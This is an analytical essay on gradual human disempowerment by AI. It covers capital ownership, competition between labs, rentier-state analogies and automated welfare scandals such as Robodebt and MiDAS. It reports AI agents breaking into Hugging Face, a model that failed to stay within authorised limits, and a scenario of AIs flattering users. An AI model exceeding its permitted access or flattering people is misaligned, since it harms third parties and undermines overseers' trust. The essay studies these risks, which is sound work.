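The researcher Tom Davidson thinks the economic part of the argument is unconvincing as stated. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition between cheap copies may push their pay down to what it costs to run them. If it doesn't, governments can tax AI income and give the money to people. In the worked example, households' share of income fell to 55% only because someone else owned half the capital. If households had owned all of it, their income would have risen from 100 to 300, and they would still have received 100% of all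 income.

Davidson expects wealth to become more concentrated. As one remedy, he suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new government decision every year.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, expects people's share to shrink even if they start out owning everything. He compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and held most of the capital, which industry needed in large amounts, yet over one or two centuries they became minor players or lost their power altogether.

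Millidge thinks this happened partly because capital took a new form. Factories and railways earned much more than land, and most of the growth came from new companies. An investor with a stake in every existing company would have missed it, just as an index fund today misses most start-ups. Landlords could charge farmers nearly all of the surplus as rent because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory owner kept more of the profit. Millidge expects people to have the same trouble with AI businesses, and whoever manages those businesses to have far more practical control than the shareholders.

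If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in every round of investment, they will have half their original share after 69 rounds. If they lose 10% each time, they will have less than half after seven. They can still get richer, as long as the economy grows faster than their share shrinks. Millidge thinks people who invest well could end up very comfortable but with almost no control.

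This calculation assumes that the owners never regain any of the share they lose. Suppose that each round they lose 1% of their share, but a tax gives them 5% of the newcomers' share. Their share then settles at about 83% instead of shrinking towards zero. So Davidson's remedy could work against slow losses if the government is willing and able to collect the tax.

The comparison with the aristocracy also has a weakness, because industrialists could keep what they earned, whereas an AI is currently property and its earnings belong to its owner. An aristocrat who had owned the industrialists would have done very well. Millidge's argument therefore depends on AIs that can build up their own wealth, but he sees little economic incentive to create such independent agents. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights, which they hope would keep the peace, would let AIs build up this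 wealth. Without such rights, the history of the aristocracy is better evidence that most people could lose out to the founders of AI companies.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also cited the aristocracy in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. As far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms, even though their country got much richer. Millidge takes a more positive view, because the aristocrats' descendants have modern medicine and easier travel.

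Duvenaud accepted that people might go on collecting a small income from capital forever, and said that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why they wouldn't. He worries that a few people would nominally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, without running it or understanding it, and that their property rights might not last. He expects this danger to come late. There might be a long period of cheap goods and luxury apartments before land or energy became scarce. Then a family living on an acre of land might seem selfish, because the same acre could be used to run millions of digital minds.

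### Would slow change give people time to respond?

Davidson thinks a gradual loss of influence is a less urgent problem than a sudden seizure of power by AI or by a small group using AI, because people could see it happening, learn what was going wrong, and use AI to help fix it. He also doubts that the people at the top would let it happen to them. A few dozen people might control the leading AI companies and governments. If their AIs did what they intended, the AIs would warn them that they were about to lose power, and a group that small should be able to reach a deal to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power in this way is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people intend.

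This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but everyone else would still lose their influence if a few dozen people kept control because they owned the companies and ran the governments. Davidson accepts that competition could produce this result without anybody planning it.

People might also have less time than the word "gradual" suggests. thezvi cites a summary by Benjamin Todd in which the process takes perhaps five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. If incomes rise for most of that time, voters will have little reason to demand a change. Under the fifth premise, the companies that gain from the process would also spend money to influence the rules that could stop it. thezvi argues that stopping companies from using AI would be harder than stopping them from developing it, because many more people and organisations would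 have to cooperate.

Davidson tried to build a convincing version of the argument himself. In one scenario, customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop selling AIs that tell unwelcome truths, and eventually even the companies' own leaders have no reliable adviser. He found this more plausible than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, since AIs have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and companies' staff would want honest answers.

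Carl Shulman replied to Christiano that AI that more or less does what people intend might not stay that way for long. People would either use it to build better AI and reverse most of the damage, or they would already have lost the ability to do so and things would get much worse. This would make a long, slow decline less likely. Duvenaud's view is fairly close to Shulman's. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people are partly disempowered gradually and then lose control to AI more abruptly.

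### Does anything push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that only makes things worse. He thinks they leave out how people interpret a technology, organise against it and change its course. Expectations alone can have large effects. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may likewise act before it does. He thinks the resulting conflict could redirect or reverse the process, or cause a sudden upheaval of its own.

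Competition, cheap copying and disinvestment are all mechanisms that could drive gradual scenarios, and Critch explains why they could keep working after the companies involved have changed. In the third version of his story, opposition fails because governments can't shut down the production web without a civil war. Critch invented that ending, so it shows how opposition could fail but doesn't give a reason to expect that it would. Jedlička is right that someone predicting a gradual loss of influence needs such a reason.

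Events at AI companies in 2026 give some evidence of how strong the pressure to compete is. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues would predict, since Anthropic in effect decided that it could stop only while it was ahead.

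A few months later, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both stopped some of their training anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped more of its work on its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

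So competition did not prevent every pause, even between two rivals. The pauses also fit Jedlička's view that trouble can produce a reaction that slows development. But they were a fairly easy test, because the August pauses lasted only weeks, the two companies slowed down at around the same time, and both could keep selling their existing models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, the only step the company committed to taking on its own was letting outside evaluators in, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A longer slowdown apparently still depended on what competitors did.

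The break-in at Hugging Face was also a specific event with an identifiable victim, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to stop. When a wholesaler lets its software buy fruit without approval, nothing goes wrong that day, and the supermarket gets its fruit for less. A better test of the argument would be whether companies like this wholesaler keep a manager in charge of buying after their competitors have stopped, and how many customers the ones that do so lose.

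## Would governments still serve citizens whose work they no longer need?

Tom Davidson proposed that the state respond to falling wages by taxing AI and giving everyone a share of the money. A government would need a reason to do this. Elections provide one, but governments also look after people because they need them. They need workers whose wages they can tax, recruits for the army, clerks to run the ministries, and citizens who mostly follow the rules unprompted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may matter even more than elections. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights, whatever its rulers thought of democracy.

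### Taxes, soldiers and cooperation

Suppose a government spends 50,000 euros on training an engineer, who then pays 5,000 euros a year more in tax. After ten years, the training has paid for itself. If AI does the engineering instead, the government can tax the company that runs the AI, and training people becomes a pure cost. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to stop investing in people for this reason. They suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies for anything close to that share, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

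The change could also leave governments short of money. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, in which income tax revenue falls sharply just as millions of people start claiming welfare. The government has to "strike a deal" with the AI companies to pay for its basic functions, and the companies gain a say in what it funds. Rich families might also become harder to tax. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profit on food, cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes nearly every step. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, it would buy and sell little that the state could tax.

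Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. A government that badly mistreats the people they come from risks a coup, and individual officers can refuse an order, as a conscript may do when told to fire on a crowd that includes someone he knows. Automated weapons would remove both restraints, and automated surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it starts. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman that offers some evidence for the effect of surveillance. They found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases helped to quell the unrest.

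Governments also rely on cooperation that they could never enforce everywhere. Most people pay their taxes without an inspector at the door, and most officials carry out policies they didn't choose. If enough people stop cooperating, a policy fails. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI staff would appeal to rulers because they wouldn't take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle. Citizens might like them too, at least at first, since crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve. But the clerks who refuse bribes are often the same people who would refuse to hand a citizen's file to the secret police, and the state would be replacing them too.

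These three kinds of dependence might not all disappear at the same time. Software could do a tax inspector's job well before any machine can clear a crowd from a street, so a government might stop needing most people's taxes while it still needed human police. The police would then have unusual influence, and they might not use it to help the unemployed.

### When rulers make concessions

Rulers have often shared wealth and power because refusing looked more dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that Western elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century for this reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance of unrest that would cost the rulers 100. Their expected loss is 20, so a concession that costs 15 and prevents the unrest is worth making. If automated policing cuts the chance of unrest to 5%, the expected loss falls to 5 and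 the same concession is no longer worthwhile. Even if the policing costs 4, the rulers' total expected loss is 9, which is less than the 15 the concession would cost.

AI could also make unrest less harmful to rulers. A general strike hurts them partly because it stops production, and Carvalho expects this threat to shrink once machines do the work. If the rulers would lose 60 from unrest instead of 100, they would refuse the concession even with human police and a 20% chance of unrest.

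| | Chance of unrest | Cost of unrest | Expected loss | Is a concession of 15 worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers, human police | 20% | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Human workers, automated police | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
| Automated factories, human police | 20% | 60 | 12 | No |
| Automated factories and police | 5% | 60 | 3 | No |

With automated police and human workers, rulers in this example would still concede up to 5 for peace. If AI made them so rich that unrest would cost them 300, even a 5% chance of it would bring the expected loss back up to 15. So the result depends on whether AI reduces the chance of unrest faster than it increases what rulers have to lose.

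This explains why rulers would give citizens money, but not why they would give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that paying people now does not guarantee that rulers will pay them later. Suppose citizens can organise a serious revolt in only one year out of five. Rulers who pay 15 in that year and nothing in the others pay 3 a year on average. Citizens who see this coming may prefer to revolt while they can. The vote solves this problem by letting citizens set the payments themselves, even in years when they cannot organise a revolt. In a later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, they say that elites may have to create democracy when repression is costly enough and nobody believes their promises. Cheap automated repression would remove the first condition.

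History only partly supports the argument. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after revolutions broke out in France and parts of Germany in 1848, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But Democratic Audit notes that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Other economists think elites widened the vote because they were competing with one another. If they are right, easier repression might matter less, because rival factions would still want elections as a way to take turns in power. Carvalho worries that AI could remove this reason for elections too, by giving the most powerful people a shared interest in protecting the AI sector.

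### What oil did to governments

No government has yet stopped needing its citizens' work, but some, known as rentier states, barely need their taxes. Hazem Beblawi defined these as states that receive large payments directly from foreigners, where only a few people help generate the money and everyone else distributes or spends it. Oil exporters in the Gulf are the usual examples.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the country's fuel exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP. Oil had a clear negative effect even after he controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country already was. By his estimate, a country with fuel exports worth 40% of GDP would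 score about 1.4 points lower five years later than an otherwise similar country with none. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but agricultural exports, which employ more people and mostly pay private farmers, did not.

Ross considered three explanations and found at least limited support for each. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off critics, it can spend more on its security forces, and it can get rich without the education and skilled jobs that make citizens harder to ignore. All three have counterparts in an economy run by AI. The link with taxes is the most disputed. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand democracy, although harsh taxes had caused revolts.

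Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. Perhaps oil-rich countries were undemocratic for reasons that had nothing to do with oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo explored this possibility using fixed effects and data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil or minerals had kept countries from becoming democratic. They judged that at most eight of the 53 countries that relied on such resources had suffered politically, and that the rest had benefited or been unaffected.

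Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis with the same data but let the effect of oil change around 1980. They found no strong effect before then and a large one afterwards, even with fixed effects. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. The two centuries of data were also less informative than they seemed, because no country produced an economically significant amount of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

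They attribute this to governments starting to collect the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and government revenues soared. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo had no control group for their 53 countries. Many oil states became more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy over the same period.

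This is a good answer to the challenge, though it comes partly from the author whose theory was being challenged. But around 1980 a wave of democratisation also spread through Latin America and later eastern Europe, where few countries lived on oil. Comparing each country with its own past doesn't fully separate the effect of that wave from the effect of oil. Latin America also fits the theory poorly. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) still saw robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian regimes last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

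### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Oil money leaves rulers a lot of choice about how to treat people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two dictatorships that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. This is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning would predict, and it suggests that citizens of states that live on resource income have the most to lose from automated policing, because their taxes already matter little and their ability to cause trouble is a large part of their remaining leverage.

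Norway is the best reason to doubt that such income has to corrupt a government. In Ross's ranking, its fuel exports were worth over 13% of GDP, slightly more than Iran's, yet it has stayed democratic and its people have benefited, with a national oil fund that holds over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and working courts, before it found oil. Norway may not be unusual in this. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

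Norway is a better precedent than Saudi Arabia for an established democracy that suddenly gets rich from AI. But Norway's government still needs its citizens' work. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, most of the rest depends on an economy in which people work, and people staff its police and civil service. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can handle a large income that requires little work, but we can't infer from it whether they would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

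### How far AI resembles oil

AI profits, unlike oil wells, can be moved to another country. Carvalho describes how an AI company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, so that they report little taxable profit. A country without AI companies of its own could then lose its income tax revenue and get little in return. Its workers would have as little bargaining power as those in a rentier state, but its government would lack the resource income that such a state receives. Carvalho therefore wants other democracies to develop AI that they own and control, although this would help citizens only if their government shared the proceeds.

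Most AI companies are also private, so their profits don't go directly to the government as oil money does in a typical rentier state. Andersen and Ross found that oil had no clear effect on democracy while private companies kept the profits, which suggests that this difference matters. If the same holds for AI, a government that leaves the profits with the companies will still need to tax ordinary people, so it has a reason to keep them working for as long as it can. Taxing AI heavily enough to replace people's wages is the policy most likely to protect incomes, but it would also make the government more like an oil state after nationalisation, when oil became harmful to democracy.

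In other ways, the comparison with oil may be too mild. Oil can pay for soldiers and officials but can't replace them, so even the richest ruler has to keep his officers happy. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving instead. But Carvalho thinks AI might turn out to be cheap to develop and run anywhere. Then no company or government could charge much for it, and there would be less rent to fight over, although employers could still do without workers.

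Pensioners may be a better guide than oil states to how a democracy would treat people who don't work. They pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Carvalho reports that poverty among old people in the United States fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and cites research that attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. People can get a lot from the state through votes alone. But pensioners can say that they earned their pensions, and most have working children who expect to retire. A generation that had never worked would have neither advantage. It would also be much larger, so it would cost more to support but have more votes.

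### Living on payments from the state

Suppose a million families each earn 2,000 euros a month and pay 30% of it in tax. If a bad policy cuts each family's wages by 200 euros a month, the government loses 60 million euros a month. Now suppose AI takes their jobs and the government pays each family the 1,400 euros it used to have after tax. The families are no poorer, but the government would now gain by making them poorer, because cutting each payment by 200 euros would save it 200 million euros a month.

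The families also have less bargaining power. A worker with a bad employer can look for another one or go on strike, but someone who lives on a state payment has only one payer and no work to withhold. Ross describes how oil states used spending to dampen demands for democracy, and how some prevented the growth of businesses and civic groups that didn't depend on them. A government that paid most people's incomes could do the same through its eligibility rules, for example by suspending payments to anyone arrested at a protest.

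Kulveit and colleagues accept that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could let people share in economic growth while they lost influence over the economy. Carvalho doubts that the payments would come. He thinks people who imagine a life of leisure on a basic income assume that democracy will survive the changes that make the income necessary. He seems too pessimistic about the early years, when workers would still have some economic power and a government could win an election by promising to pay. His worry fits the later years better, when a government that no longer needed its voters might break that promise.

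Giving people assets would reduce this dependence. A government can end a payment by leaving it out of next year's budget, but to take people's shares, it has to seize them openly and probably defend the seizure in court. This is an advantage of Davidson's plan, in which people invest what they receive and live on the returns. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, belongs to the state, so a Norwegian who dislikes the government can't sell her 300,000 dollars' worth of it. Owning shares doesn't protect people completely, because they still need the state to enforce their rights. Giving people shares would work best while the government still needed their work, because they would then have the most power to insist on keeping them.

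Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. People who lived on state payments would then be sure of some seats, and members chosen this way wouldn't need campaign donors. The usual objection is that people picked at random lack expertise, but he thinks this will matter less when AI can supply it. The members would still need a way to tell whether the AI was giving them good advice, especially about how to tax the company that made it.

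## What has happened when governments let algorithms decide people's cases?

Governments gave software part of the job of checking benefit claims long before AI came near human level. Courts and public inquiries have examined three of the worst results in detail: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and MiDAS, a system that accused people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. In each case the government wanted to catch fraud or get money back, and it left claimants to prove they had done nothing wrong.

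### Robodebt

In May 2015, Australia's government announced a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpayments from claimants who had misreported their earnings. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, later investigated the scheme. In its overview, included in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), the commission says officials compared tax and benefit records for three financial years and found 866,857 possible overpayments. Staff had been reviewing about 20,000 such files a year, so checking them all at that pace would have taken more than forty years.

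Officials told Cabinet to expect gross savings of A$1.1 billion from these cases, or about A$1,270 each. But a mismatch between two records doesn't always mean someone was overpaid, and the commission thought staff had probably already found most of the money in the files they had reviewed.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit someone had received, the department demanded that they repay the excess unless they showed that their real income was different.

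Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight only while she is out of work, and reports everything correctly. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
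| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit the software would allow | Not claimed | A$75 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$425 |

The software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing. That is A$850 above the limit, so it reduces her entitlement by A$425 a fortnight, and after 13 fortnights she has a false debt of A$5,525. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the bill to A$6,077.50. Averaging also understates her income for the fortnights she worked, but this doesn't help her because she claimed no payments then.

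Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Officials had sometimes used it before Robodebt, usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence that their pay was steady. They also knew that it worked badly without such evidence. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the department that ran the scheme found in 2014 that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff had calculated by hand. Some of those claimants probably did owe money, but averaging could not show how much. When the social policy professor Peter Whiteford noticed the flaw in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

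Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would read the file, contact the claimant and ask the employer for details if necessary. Under Robodebt, claimants had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many had moved or no longer checked an account they had used years before. Even so, the department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online. By late January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

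The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same wages twice. But fixing these faults would not have helped the fruit picker, whose debt came from the averaging rule working as intended. In 2017, after bad publicity, the minister responsible added a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. The extra step did not change the rule, so the averaging continued for more than two years.

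The Australian government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The scheme lasted so long partly because the department avoided losing in public. A tribunal that reviews government decisions repeatedly rejected averaged debts. The department corrected those cases without appealing and kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Officials also misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, about 2014 legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. In 2019, two claimants went to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first one's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge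 could rule on averaging. The government's Solicitor-General then advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and in November the minister announced that the department would stop relying on it.

The government refunded and cancelled debts in 2020, and Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, approved a further settlement of about A$112 million. At the time, he saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain what had happened as a massive "stuff-up". The royal commission found much more evidence, including deliberate attempts to conceal the legal problem. Another judge, Beach, therefore let the claimants add a claim that officials had abused their powers, and approved another A$475 million in compensation.

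About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to the broadcaster SBS. After the company that funded the lawsuit takes its A$35 million, about A$3,500 will be left for each of them on average. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after some of them received their first letter.

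*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This seems to include all the cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect, so its real loss was smaller. But the savings fell far short of the forecast, and the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

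The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance. After a gang helped people from Bulgaria claim Dutch benefits fraudulently, politicians demanded tougher checks. In 2013 the tax office set up a fraud programme that had to recover enough money to cover its own costs. Two parliamentary committees investigated the consequences, in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) and *Blind to People and the Law* (2024).

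The most damaging rule was older than the fraud programme and didn't need an algorithm. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax office often demanded the whole year's allowance back. Suppose childcare costs 10,000 euros, and a mother gets an allowance of 8,000 but can prove she paid only 1,900 of the remaining 2,000. Under this all-or-nothing rule she would owe the full 8,000 euros, while recalculating her 80% allowance on the proven costs of 9,900 euros would leave her owing 80.

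The algorithm was a machine-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and sent the highest scores to staff for checking. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was discriminatory, and later fined the tax office 2.75 million euros. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they had little to go on beyond the score.

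Officials came to suspect many parents without using the model. A fraud team investigated childminding agencies and sometimes stopped payments to all of an agency's customers, assuming that 80% of them were guilty. Officials did use the model to help decide whom to look at, but it was the all-or-nothing rule that turned small gaps in paperwork into ruinous debts. Describing the scandal simply as an algorithm falsely accusing people is therefore misleading.

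Parents had little success in court for years, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the tax office's reading of the law. It changed its position in October 2019, after sustained pressure from a lawyer for some of the parents, two journalists and a few members of parliament. The government resigned in January 2021. By 2025, the state had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least 30,000 euros, and was still working through claims for further losses. Child protection authorities had also taken more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, although Statistics Netherlands, which counted them, could not establish that the scandal was the cause.

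### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to replace an older one, reduce manual work and catch more fraud. Fraud findings also brought in money, because anyone found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Someone found guilty of fraudulently collecting $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest, and the agency could take the money from their wages or tax refund.

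MiDAS compared claimants' reports with information from employers. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that they had stopped using when they found a job. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could automatically be recorded as having committed fraud, even though fraud requires an intention to deceive and nobody had to look for evidence of one.

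The claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* described an error much like Robodebt's. They said MiDAS spread a person's earnings across a whole quarter, so someone who truthfully reported no income for a week could appear to have lied. A federal appeals court let much of the case proceed in 2019. At that stage it had to take the claimants' account as true, so its decision doesn't establish how often this happened.

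*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the agency reviewed 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 85% of the fraud findings were incorrect. In another 22,589 cases, a person had been involved at some point, and 44% of those findings were incorrect. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two error rates doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. These figures imply about 44,000 false findings of fraud in less than two years.

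The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone in 2015, the same year claimants, a trade union and a legal charity sued the agency in federal court. It had refunded about $21 million by 2017. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

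### Bad software and bad rules

One way to separate what came from the software from what came from the government is to imagine changing only one of them.

| | If officials had only repaired the software | If officials had only changed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging would still have created false debts for people with irregular work | Without proof of steady pay, an average could not have created a debt, but technical faults would still have caused some errors |
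| Dutch childcare benefits | Without nationality in the risk model, a small gap in the paperwork could still have cost a year's allowance | The model would still have treated foreigners as riskier, but most of those with small gaps would have owed small amounts |
| MiDAS | Silence would still have counted as fraud | Staff would have had to find evidence of intent, so there would have been far fewer accusations |

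Changing the rule would have prevented more of the harm each time, but it would also have undermined the planned savings. Careful checks take staff, and a department that promises large savings from hundreds of thousands of old cases can't afford to investigate each one. The commission called low human involvement critical to Robodebt's predicted savings. The demand for savings therefore explains much of what looks like bad design.

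But the software mattered a great deal. Australian officials could have applied an unlawful rule by hand, but at their old pace they would have reached about 20,000 people a year. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. Limited staffing had been an accidental safeguard because it gave officials a reason to start with the strongest cases and kept a mistake from reaching as many people before someone complained. Any government that automates case decisions removes this safeguard, even if it isn't trying to save money.

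Robodebt also fits poorly with the idea of software quietly taking over policy, because somebody chose the averaging rule. But officials removed the word "averaging" from the proposal that went to Cabinet and wrote that there would be no change in how income was assessed. The commission concluded that this was likely to mislead ministers who didn't know the history. Software helped the officials carry out a policy that most of the Cabinet had not knowingly approved, which is an example of the principal-agent problem.

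The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way for people to challenge them, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia. The law professor Terry Carney, whose criticism of averaging had helped one tribunal member to reject it in 2018, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons why such schemes arise. This seems right, because publishing a formula helps people to challenge it but doesn't remove a minister's incentive to seek A$1.7 billion.

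### Better predictions in New York and Colorado

These failures don't show that officials make better decisions when they work alone. Bail is a good test because a judge has to predict something that later either happens or doesn't. New York law required judges to base pretrial release on the risk that the defendant would miss his court date. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the judges' choices with those of a model trained on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

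Comparing a model's decisions with a judge's is hard because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, use the model to pick the ten riskiest to jail, and count how many of the remaining 80 missed their court dates. They then compare this with the count for the stricter judge's 80. If fewer people in the model's group missed court, the model chose better than the stricter judge, and the researchers never had to guess what anyone jailed by the lenient judge would have done.

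In the main simulation, following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released did not return to court. Following the model could also have improved results while jailing a smaller proportion of Black and Hispanic defendants.

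These are large gains, but the model never decided a real case. The comparison between judges works only for defendants whom at least the lenient judges released, so the estimated reduction in jailing depends more heavily on assumptions about people whose behaviour nobody observed. Judges may also have considered things the model ignored, such as whether a defendant would lose his job in jail. Judges given the model's advice might not have followed it, so the real effect could have been much smaller.

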